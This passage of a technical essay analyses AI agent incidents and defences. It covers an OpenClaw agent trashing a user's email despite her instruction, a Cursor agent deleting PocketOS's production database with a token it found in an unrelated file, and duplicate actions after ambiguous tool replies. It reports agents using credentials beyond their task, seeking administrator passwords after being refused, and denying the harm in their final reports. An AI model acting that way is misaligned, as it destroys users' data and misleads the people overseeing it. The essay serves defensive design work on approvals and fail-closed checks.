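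Whether an instruction survives compaction depends partly on the summariser's prompt. The default compaction prompt in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, lists the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A prohibition could go under the last of these, but it has no heading of its own. A summary that read "the user wants old email cleaned up" would fairly describe Yue's task but omit the one condition she had put on it.

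Inspect also has a gentler method, which removes the model's old reasoning first and then old tool results. In an inbox task, most of the context is probably email text returned by tools, so removing it would free a lot of space without deleting anything the user wrote.

### How far the explanation goes

Yue attributes the lost instruction to compaction, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an entry in a third-party archive of OpenClaw incidents, notes the lack of public session logs, a full prompt transcript or a developer post-mortem.

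Even if Yue is right about how the deletions began, compaction does not easily explain why they continued, because "Do not do that" was a new message and OpenClaw's compaction is supposed to leave recent messages intact. The model may have received the message only after a long command had finished, or received it and carried on anyway. Before the incident, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she told a commenter that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out yet.

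When she confronted the agent afterwards, it answered, "I violated it." This answer is weak evidence that the model had her instruction during the run, because she had just told it that it had deleted emails without approval.

### Why silence is not permission

On Yue's account, the agent had no record of a prohibition and acted as though it had permission. It had no record of permission either, and a fail-closed system would treat the deletions as unapproved when it doesn't know whether the user has approved them.

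The absence of a prohibition is some evidence that the user has not set one. Its strength depends on how often users set such limits and how often summaries lose them. Let π be the share of clean-up tasks in which the user has told the agent to wait, and d the chance that compaction drops that instruction. If the agent finds no such instruction in its context, the probability that the user gave one anyway is

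πd / (πd + 1 − π).

With π = 0.5 and d = 0.02, this is 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent. An agent that reasoned perfectly would be 98 per cent sure it was free to delete, which is short of the 99.8 per cent threshold in the first section. For the agent to reach that threshold, the summariser would have to preserve the instruction about 998 times in 1,000. A large inbox also needs several compactions. If each has a 2 per cent chance of losing the instruction, ten compactions have an 18 per cent chance of losing it.

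If the user can recover everything from the trash, the lower threshold of 83 per cent for soft deletes applies, and the agent's 98 per cent is enough. But a lost instruction affects every message the agent handles afterwards, so the user may have to look through and restore hundreds of emails.

### An approval that the delete tool can check

The fail-closed alternative is to record permission instead of prohibition, and to keep the record where the delete tool can read it. The agent draws up a list of messages, and the program shows it to the user. The user approves it through a button or command that the agent cannot operate. The program then stores the approval outside the conversation, with the account, the action, the identifier of each message and an expiry time. Each deletion has to pass this check:

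```
trash(account, ids):
    try:
        approval = approvals.find(account, "trash")
    on error or timeout:
        return refuse("approval status unknown")

    if approval is missing or expired:
        return refuse("no current approval")

    if any id in ids is not in approval.ids:
        return refuse("message outside the approved set")

    return move_to_trash(ids)
```

Compaction can't remove this approval, because the program stores it outside the conversation. If the program loses the record for some other reason, the tool deletes nothing. With this check in place, Yue would have come back to find her inbox intact and some failed attempts to delete from it, whether the model had lost her instruction, misread it or ignored it.

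| What the system records | Where it keeps the record | What happens if the record disappears |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete until I tell you" | Conversation | The model sees no limit and may delete |
| "Always ask before deleting" | Memory file | The model sees no limit and may delete |
| "The user approved these 212 messages" | Conversation | A cautious model asks again, but nothing forces it to |
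| "The user approved these 212 messages" | Store that the delete tool checks | The tool refuses |

The approval has to cover a fixed list of individual messages, because a search such as "everything older than 15 February" can match messages that the user never saw on the list. A fixed list also lets the user answer once instead of hundreds of times, which should make them less tempted to approve without reading.

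The check works only if the agent has no other way to delete mail. Yue's agent worked by running commands, including a command-line program for Gmail. If an agent can run that program with full access to the mailbox, it can delete mail without approval, even if it also has a checked delete tool. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the agent read-only access and let only the checked tool use the credential that can move mail to the trash.

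### The rule in the memory file

After the deletions, the agent apologised and told Yue, "It won't happen again." It said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute".

The new rule is less likely to be lost than the old instruction because it is in OpenClaw's long-term memory file, MEMORY.md. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of each session, and Tom's Hardware notes that its contents effectively survive compaction. But like the message Yue typed into the chat, the rule is text that has to reach the model, and the model then has to follow it. If either step fails, the delete command still runs. The next section describes an agent that broke its written rules.

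The file also may not reach the model. OpenClaw leaves a memory file out of the automatic context if it has recorded the file's origin as untrusted, and writes a warning to a log. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but it also means the model would not receive any rule about deletions in that file. Yue's search for "be proactive" lines shows a related problem, since even a specialist could not be sure which written instructions her agent was still receiving.

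Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that the model treats its instruction and memory files as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells users to write a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does, if they want to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

OpenClaw can also prompt the agent to save important notes to memory just before a compaction. This could preserve an instruction like Yue's if the model recognised it as important. But the step is optional, and if it fails, OpenClaw goes ahead with the compaction and the session continues, so the safeguard fails open.

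### What OpenClaw has changed

The quickest change was to the stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the change, only the command "/stop" and six other messages ended a run: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The program compared the whole message with this list, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, though "stop" alone would have worked.

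The change added 14 phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. It did not yet cover "do not do that", as one of the tests confirmed. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the release added that phrase too, along with stop words in other languages. All three of Yue's orders would now end a run. The Openclaw Newsletter of 25 February listed the release alongside the story of her inbox.

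The phrase must still be the entire message, because "stop sending me these newsletters" may be a request about newsletters. As a result, "stop, those are the wrong emails" does not trigger the command. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the program by default passes other messages to the model at its next step, as guidance for the current run. Users can instead choose a setting called "interrupt", under which any new message aborts the run. This is the fail-closed choice, but it means that even a harmless question interrupts the work. Background commands may need a separate instruction to end them.

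An approval requirement prevents even the first deletion, whereas a stop command helps only after somebody notices what the agent is doing. OpenClaw already had an approval requirement before the incident, when it was called Clawdbot. Clawdbot's *Exec approvals* describes a prompt that shows the user the full command and offers to allow it once, allow it always or deny it. If nobody answered in time, the program denied the command.

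The February release closed some gaps in this system. One fix makes the program refuse a command wrapped in more layers of other commands than it can inspect. Another ties the text the user sees to the full command, so that a user cannot approve one command and run a different one. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the approval settings are in a file on the computer that runs the commands. Compaction therefore does not affect them. When a command needs approval and the program has no way to ask for it, OpenClaw denies the command by default.

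All of this applies only if the user turns approvals on. In a May 2026 version of its security guide, OpenClaw says that commands run without approval prompts by default on a machine with one trusted user, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Yue has not said which settings she used.

Even with approvals on, the user would be approving a command, not the named list of messages described above. If that command is "trash everything older than 15 February", the user has to work out which emails it will match. "Allow always" is riskier. If a user chooses it for a harmless search and the permission covers the whole mail program, the agent can later delete mail without asking.

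## A production database deleted on a guess about its scope

Yue had deliberately given her agent access to her mailbox. Two months later, a coding agent deleted a company's live database using access that nobody had meant to give it.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It was using the AI agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It deleted the production database, which customers depend on.

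### Nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login that did not fit the system it was trying to use. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

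To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string that a program uses in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token to Railway in a single "volumeDelete" request, and Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups, and Crane says deleting it took nine seconds.

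On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored its newest separate backup, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

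### Where the reports disagree

Crane and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both say the agent was working in staging. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) calls the task "routine infrastructure optimisation", a phrase not in Crane's post. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. That description fits what the agent could reach better than what PocketOS had asked it to do.

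Crane and Railway both say the token came from Railway. By September, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) had described it instead as a key for Amazon's cloud.

The accounts differ most about the recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be this case, without naming PocketOS, and says nobody could recover the backups. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday evening but that a three-month gap remained. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, says the customer was back up with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data. The three-month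 gap matches PocketOS's position on Saturday, when it had only the old backup, so a full recovery is most likely, although only Railway's account says that all the data was recovered.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive published their reports. Cursor's side is therefore missing, apart from the product claims that Crane quotes against it.

### The agent's "confession"

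When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not verified this or read Railway's documentation. Crane presents the reply as a confession.

Like the reply from Yue's agent, this text came after the deletion, in answer to a message that assumed a fault. It is not a record of the process that produced the request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot.

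Some of the reply can be checked. Crane confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion, and a session log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation. It is harder to confirm that the agent guessed, because a guess implies that it had considered the volume's scope. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models in them. A judge model read 164 harmful sessions from two of those models and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before acting. In 64 of those sessions, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard.

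Agents can also describe their actions too favorably. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message. Wang and colleagues therefore used code to judge harm from the final state of the files and databases rather than from the agents' accounts.

The reply also quotes a rule against destructive "git commands" (git is a tool that tracks versions of code). This deletion went through Railway's API, so the rule as worded did not cover it. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to lists of exclusions applies here.

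### Four facts that nobody confirmed

The deletion was safe only if the volume served staging alone, PocketOS had approved the token for this use, a recent backup would survive the deletion, and someone wanted the volume deleted. Railway both ran the API and issued the token, so it appears once in the table.

| Precondition | The model | The editor | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume serves only staging | Could look it up | Sees only an identifier in the command | Holds the record |
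| The token is approved for this use | Could ask the user | Could restrict which credentials commands can use | Knows what the token permits, not what PocketOS wanted |
| A recent backup will survive | Could read the documentation | Has no record | Knows what the deletion will remove |
| Somebody asked for the deletion | Could reread the conversation | Could hold the command for approval | Could ask the account's owner |

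### Which environment the volume served

The request named the volume by an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mention staging, so Railway could not detect that the agent might be targeting the wrong volume. A conditional delete could include the intended environment. The following is a sketch, not a Railway feature.

```
delete_volume("3d2c42fb-...",
              only_if_environments = ["staging"])
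```

The server would compare the list with its own record and refuse the deletion if the record showed production, both environments or no environment. The match has to be exact because a test that only looked for "staging" in the record would allow the deletion of a volume that staging and production shared.

This condition would not catch every wrong volume. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database service that could not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one through the API to clear the conflict, but that volume held the production data. Both volumes were attached to the same service, so a check of the environment would probably have passed.

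Ordinary permissions don't protect production data if one account can reach both staging and production. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used a script to run a clean-up meant for staging on production data in three database systems. They tried an account with reduced rights, a filter that blocks dangerous commands, and both together. The clean-up destroyed production data every time, because the account had the right to delete rows in both environments and the command looked normal. A separate staging account with no rights in production prevents this, provided the agent cannot find another credential.

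Acting on the wrong target is also the most common cause of harm in the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. It accounts for 23 of the 72 that did damage outside tests and demonstrations.

### What the token allowed

A working token shows only that Railway will accept it. Railway would have confirmed that the token permitted deletions if the agent had checked. Only PocketOS knew that the token was meant for managing domains.

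A fail-closed agent would have used only the credentials it had been given for the task. When it hit the credential mismatch, it would have stopped and reported that the staging login did not work, that it had found another token in an unrelated file, and that it did not know whether it was allowed to use that token. A code editor can enforce this limit by blocking the agent's access to files that contain other credentials.

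Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane says every Railway token has full power, with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

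Abdelwahab is right about environments, but he doesn't describe a token that can change domains but not delete volumes. He mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through a user's Railway login. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live service, so even a narrower token would have been a production token and might still have been able to delete this volume.

Experiments also suggest that a refusal can lead an agent to look for another credential. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts with reduced rights and hid an administrator's password in a database table. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they rarely came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, mostly after the database had refused a command. These are small models, and the researchers also develop a database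 tool, but the order of events was the same at PocketOS, where the agent looked for a token after its first login failed.

### Where the backups lay

Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", a line Crane says was buried. The agent could have read the warning, but Railway was better placed to act on it. Its software could have refused the request with a message that the deletion would remove every backup and that the customer had no other copy on record.

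A surviving backup, like a soft delete, only lowers L in the decision rule. An agent that can't locate a backup should assume there is none.

Agents may also delete a backup because they can reach it. Kaya and colleagues stored a copy of the orders table beside the original. With default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of those the agent had destroyed only this copy. In 154 of the 215, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on it. In the other 61, the agent was trying to free disk space.

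PocketOS did have a copy that the agent could not reach. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who don't set up backups. He also says the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, whereas Crane claimed they were gone. Neither Crane nor the agent could have counted on the disaster backup, since even Railway was unsure about recovery a day later.

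### Whether anyone had asked for a deletion

The agent could see from the conversation that no one had asked it to delete anything. The editor could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments, but he does not say whether PocketOS required approval for each command.

An approval prompt would have needed to name the production volume and its backups, because the raw request shows only an identifier.

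Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, wouldn't stop an agent using an API, because the agent could send the name with its request. His other examples, a text message or an email to the owner, would work if the agent couldn't read them.

Wang and colleagues tested confirmation with a simulated user who approved only what the task called for. None of the five models caused harm in any of the 135 sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defense (94 of 234). Real users also get tired of prompts. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched approvals off because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents then deleted tables in production systems. Both were scratch tables the developers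 meant to rebuild, so the team lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents.

Crane also complains that Railway's API gave no warning that the volume contained production data. Wang and colleagues tested warnings on incidents that a model had already repeated at least twice in three runs. When a note after each tool output described the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5 per cent). Without the consequence in the note, it caused harm in 58 per cent. Even with the full note, the worst of the other models caused harm in 62 per cent of sessions, so a warning is worth adding but can't replace a guard.

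### The dispute over responsibility

Crane puts most of the blame on Railway because its API deleted production data on a single request, its tokens had too much power, and it stored backups in the volume they were meant to protect. He also blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not stop the agent. He wants the systems that carry out deletions, rather than written rules, to enforce the limits.

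A post by antjanlaban, another Railway customer, supports the case against Railway. The customer deleted the wrong volume on 13 April through the same API request, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that volumes deleted in the dashboard were recoverable for 48 hours, while the API "bypasses this safeguard", so at least one employee knew about the gap. The customer wrote "I deleted" and did not mention an agent, which suggests that the gap also put people at risk when they deleted volumes themselves.

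Crane's critics focus on the token. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the problems in Crane's post. One reply said users would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes. Crane partly answers this by saying that PocketOS did not know what the token could do. But PocketOS had still left a long-lived credential in a file that its agent could open.

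PocketOS's backups are harder to defend. A daily copy outside Railway would have cut the gap in its data from three months to a day, regardless of what the token allowed. Crane himself tells other customers that Railway's volume backups shouldn't be their only copy.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) calls the case a layered failure, which seems right. PocketOS was best placed to keep the token away from the agent. But only Railway could have checked the volume's environment and made the deletion reversible for every customer, including those who make the same mistake by hand.

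### What Railway changed, and what an undo period cannot do

Railway now applies the dashboard's 48-hour soft delete to API requests and delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the company will review how it presents token choices. He recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. He writes that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. But the PocketOS agent used a token from a file, and if a customer adopts the new server but leaves an old token on disk, an agent could still use that token.

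With the soft delete, Crane could probably have had the PocketOS database back that afternoon, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. Abdelwahab concludes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of immediate, permanent loss through this request, but an agent could still take a live service offline.

An outage does harm even if the owner recovers every record. If that harm is 50 times the benefit of a correct deletion, the decision rule still requires the agent to be 98 per cent sure (50/51). Recovery also depends on the owner noticing the deletion in time. People notice within minutes when a booking system disappears, but if a volume serves only a monthly report and is deleted at a random point in a 30-day month, the chance that the report falls due within 48 hours is 1 in 15.

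The undo period covers only the operations its designer included. ClickHouse, one of the database systems Kaya and colleagues tested, can restore a dropped table for eight minutes by default, but it cannot restore rows deleted from a table that still exists. In 68 of 432 ClickHouse trials, agents destroyed protected data, and 17 of the losses were permanent even though the recovery test ran within seconds. Similarly, Railway's change does not help when an agent logs into a database and deletes all its bookings, because the volume still exists.

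Separate backups cover more kinds of mistake. In the scripted tests, they undid every loss of protected data on four database systems. Kaya and colleagues caution that they made each backup just before the mistake, with no new data in between, whereas PocketOS's backup was three months old. Restoring data may also leave other damage. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake was still there after the restore, so the owner would have to find and remove it.

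## Tool calls that report failure after they have succeeded

Railway's API deleted the PocketOS volume and reported the deletion correctly. In other cases, a server's reply can be wrong or fail to arrive. Suppose an assistant asks a mail provider to send an email and records a timeout after 30 seconds, but the provider sends the email anyway. If the assistant tries again, the recipient gets the message twice.

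Mail servers had this fault long before AI agents did. In *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, Partridge (1988) traced many duplicate emails to connections that broke after the receiving server had accepted a message but before its reply reached the sending server. Both servers then had a copy and tried to deliver it. The gap between acceptance and reply could last several minutes, because some servers expanded whole mailing lists before replying. Partridge advised receiving servers to reply before processing messages, and sending servers to wait at least five minutes for a reply before giving up. This makes duplicates rarer, but a reply can still get lost.

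### The fault in AI agents

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied this fault in agents. They call a tool "atomic" if its reply faithfully describes what changed, and they examined four ways in which a tool can fall short of that:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the server carries out the action, but the reply doesn't reach the agent in time.
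- **Delayed visibility:** the action works, but a read soon afterwards still shows the old state.
- **Partial success:** the server applies only some of the changes, and may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because something else has changed the record since the agent last read it.

An agent that trusts a tool's reply can resend something that was already sent, or report an invoice as recorded when half of its fields are empty.

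Their remedy is a wrapper, code that sits between the model and the tool. For each action, a developer writes a verifier, a read-only check of whether the intended effect is present. It can return true, false or unknown. The wrapper then works as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeat.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on to the model.
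3. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits briefly and runs the verifier.
4. On "true", it reports success and does not repeat the request.
5. On "false", it sends the request again with the same key.
6. On "unknown", it goes round again. When it runs out of rounds, it reports failure.

The last step is a mistake. The wrapper reports a lasting "unknown" to the model as "failure", and a model that receives "failure" after a send will probably try again. The new attempt may carry a new key, because the key depends partly on the time. With the single retry that the study allowed, the printed algorithm also ends its loop straight after the second attempt and returns "failure" without reading the reply. The program that ran the experiments may handle both cases better.

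### What the wrapper achieved

The study used simulated services and one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected timeouts with a probability of 5 per cent at the low fault level and 35 per cent at the high level. The other three faults had equal or lower probabilities. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 runs.

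| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates at every level, but the baseline was weak because its prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks.

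The paper reports a significant fall in duplicates in every setting, but its table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also counts success generously. At the high fault level, it counts every customer run by the wrapped agent as a success, although a fifth of those runs contained a repeated action.

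A separate run of the customer task compared three versions. The baseline succeeded about 58 per cent of the time and produced duplicates in 42 per cent of runs. The full wrapper had a 72 per cent success rate and a 28 per cent duplicate rate. A version that checked but never retried had rates of 80 and 20 per cent, respectively. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat the two versions with checks as comparable, so the difference between them may be chance, but leaving out the retry did not measurably worsen the results.

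They acknowledge that two simulated workflows with hand-written verifiers may not represent real services, and that the wrapper can't prevent errors when the verifier sees old or incomplete data.

### Requests that arrive late

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services in 25,930 episodes. When a server had carried out an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes. Even without a wrapper, they read the state before deciding whether to retry.

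The same models did much worse when the timed-out request did not take effect until 90 seconds after the agent sent it. They read the state, found nothing, repeated the action and created a duplicate in 56 per cent of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68 per cent. When the network delivered a request twice, the six models created duplicates in 74 per cent of episodes, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

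Li also ran the verify-before-retry wrapper, without its keys, on four models. The share of episodes in which each action happened exactly once stayed at about 72 per cent. Only the weakest model improved, by three percentage points, so the wrapper mostly adds a check that strong models already make.

When Li added the kind of automatic retry that many software libraries use by default, the exactly-once share fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The retry hid the first error from the model, so the model could not check whether the original request had taken effect. Nottingham quotes an older web standard that forbids a program from automatically retrying a request that is unsafe to repeat, unless the program can tell that the original never took effect.

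### A reply that may or may not have gone out

Suppose an assistant sends a user's reply to a client through Microsoft Graph, and the call times out although Graph has accepted the message. The assistant finds a copy in Drafts and nothing in Sent Items. It can resend the reply, delete the apparently leftover draft, or stop.

The copy in Drafts is equally consistent with a failed send and a successful one. Microsoft explains that when a program creates and sends a message in one call, Outlook saves the message in Drafts and accepts the request. The server moves the message to Sent Items only after the transport service has copied it.

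Errors from Graph are ambiguous too. A forum user, IT development (2025), reported in *Graph API sendMail succeeds but Guzzle throws RequestException* that recipients received emails for which Graph had returned errors such as "UnknownError". A Microsoft moderator replied that the server may accept a request even though the client has timed out, but then described internal server errors as safe to retry. That does not follow, because retrying an accepted request sends a second email.

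| What really happened | Resend | Delete the draft | Stop and keep the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph never accepted the message | Client gets one email | Client gets nothing, and the text is gone | Client waits |
| Graph accepted it and is processing it | Client gets two emails | The email may never go out | Client gets one email |
| Graph has sent and filed it | Client gets two emails | The sent copy may be lost | Client gets one email |

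The middle entry for deletion is based on the developer's report in *Add support for not saving item in SentItems when sending Draft*, and the entry below it is based on the draft-to-sent race. Deleting the draft is the worst choice in the first row, and its only benefit in the other rows is a tidier folder. Stopping does harm only if Graph never accepted the message, and the user can fix that by sending the draft later.

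### Why an empty Sent folder proves little

Li's simulated mail service has a Sent folder that can run two minutes behind. With the late request described above, and a timeout after 30 seconds, a careful assistant can still go wrong:

- 0 seconds: The assistant sends the reply.
- 30 seconds: The call times out.
- 90 seconds: The provider accepts the delayed request and sends the email.
- 150 seconds: The assistant, having waited two minutes since the error, searches the Sent folder. The search shows the folder as it was at 30 seconds, so the assistant finds nothing and sends the reply again.
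- 210 seconds: The first email appears in the folder.

In the late-request episodes, 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating the action, and each created a duplicate. Nearly all had counted the lag from the error, but they should have counted it from when the request took effect, which was unknown.

Let q be the probability, before the search, that the provider has accepted or will accept the request, and v the chance that an accepted message would be visible by now. If the assistant finds nothing, the probability that the email has gone or will go is

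q(1 − v) / (1 − qv).

With q = 0.5 and v = 0, this probability is still 0.5, so the assistant has learned nothing from the search. With v = 0.5, it falls to one third. "Not found" means "not sent" only when v reaches 1. If the program used Microsoft Graph's option not to save a copy, v stays at 0 however long the assistant waits.

Li proves that reading alone cannot solve this without a limit on how late a request can be. Suppose an assistant always resends a lost request within T seconds. If a request is instead late by more than T plus the folder's lag, the assistant sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, up to the moment of resending. It therefore sends a duplicate.

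Waiting works if the provider states a short maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds plus the folder's lag raised the share of actions performed exactly once to 99 per cent. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84 per cent even with a one-hour wait. Li notes that few services publish a maximum delay.

A poor check can also be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated actions in 31 per cent of episodes when they could read only delayed data, but in 13 per cent when they could not read the result at all. With no way to check, they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but real operators sometimes won't, so the 13 per cent figure is probably too low.

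### How an idempotency key makes a resend safe

An idempotency key lets the assistant repeat a request without knowing whether the first one arrived. AgentMail, an email service for AI agents, explains how this works in *How do I prevent duplicate sends?*. The program attaches a key, which is a label such as "order-4821-confirmation", to the request. AgentMail sends the email and stores the result under that key. If the program repeats the request with the same key, AgentMail returns the original message's identifier and doesn't send another email.

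If a repeated request arrives while AgentMail is still processing the first, AgentMail returns a conflict error, and the program should wait and then send the identical request again. AgentMail also returns a conflict error if the text has changed. A language model may word an email differently on each attempt, so AgentMail tells developers to store the first version and resend it.

Sending an email from a saved draft gives some protection against duplicates, even without an idempotency key. Like Gmail, AgentMail deletes a draft after sending it, so a second attempt to send the same draft fails with "not found". But an assistant that takes "not found" to mean the send failed may write a new draft and send that. With a key, AgentMail responds to the second attempt by returning the original message, so the assistant learns that the email was sent.

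Li let agents attach an idempotency key to every action that was unsafe to repeat. They did so in 98 per cent of episodes without special instructions, and the rate of duplicates after a late request fell from 61 to 9 per cent. There were no duplicates in the 432 cases where the agent retried with the original key, but there were duplicates in 68 per cent of the 56 cases where the first attempt had no key. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both created a duplicate. The code around the model should therefore create the key before the first attempt, save it, and reuse it for every retry.

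Idempotency keys also expire. AgentMail keeps them for 24 hours after a completed send, the messaging company Bird for 3 hours, and Nylas for 1 hour. An agent that resumes a task the next morning with an expired key can send the email again. According to Nylas' *Idempotent send requests*, Nylas does not pass keys on to Google or Microsoft, so the keys cover only the connection between the program and Nylas.

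Services differ in what they do when protection against duplicate requests is missing. AgentMail's *Idempotent Requests* says the service rejects an empty idempotency key with an error, which is failing closed. According to Bird's *Idempotency*, Bird carries out a request with an empty key, but without the protection. If the protection is unavailable when a request with a key arrives, Bird refuses to carry out that attempt.

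### Why a key does not make a deletion safe

Bird accepts keys on deletions as well as sends. In the earlier example of "delete the oldest backup", a key would prevent a retry from deleting the next-oldest backup too, but it would not show that the first backup was safe to delete. Jena notes in a draft internet specification that web standards already class deletion as idempotent. This means that repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once, whether or not it deletes the right item.

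A stored reply can also be out of date. If an assistant deletes an item, the user restores it, and the assistant repeats the request with the same key, Bird can return the original success without deleting anything. The assistant then treats the item as deleted, although in this case the mistake protects the user's data.

A late deletion is more dangerous. Suppose an assistant's request to delete an abandoned draft times out, and the assistant checks and finds the draft still there. The user then adds two paragraphs before the delayed request arrives and deletes the draft. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the delayed request is the first to reach the server with that key. A conditional delete would prevent it, because the server would reject the request after finding that the draft's version had changed. The system still needs separate checks that the assistant chose the right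 draft and that a policy allowed the deletion, which the next section covers.

### When to keep reading and when to stop

After an unknown outcome, an assistant can reconcile, which means reading again until the state is known, or refuse, which means taking no further action and reporting "unknown". Reconciling makes sense while another read could still settle the matter. A program without a key could do both:

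```
after_timeout(message):
    until deadline:
        if found_in_sent(message):
            return "sent"
        if delivery_failure_notice(message):
            return "delivery failed"
        wait

    return "unknown"    # do not resend; keep the draft
```

This code never treats "not found" as "not sent". It gives a definite answer only when it has positive evidence, such as a copy in Sent Items or the failure notice that Outlook puts in the sender's inbox when it cannot process a message. The final line returns "unknown" where the printed wrapper returns "failure". If the provider supports keys, the program can also resolve the outcome by repeating the identical request with the same unexpired key until it gets a definite reply. Bird tells developers to keep the outcome unresolved once the key expires, and to establish what happened before sending again with any key.

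If the provider publishes its maximum delay and how long its folders take to update, the deadline should cover the sum of the two. Otherwise, the deadline is a judgement about how long the user can wait for an answer, and reaching it doesn't show whether the email was sent.

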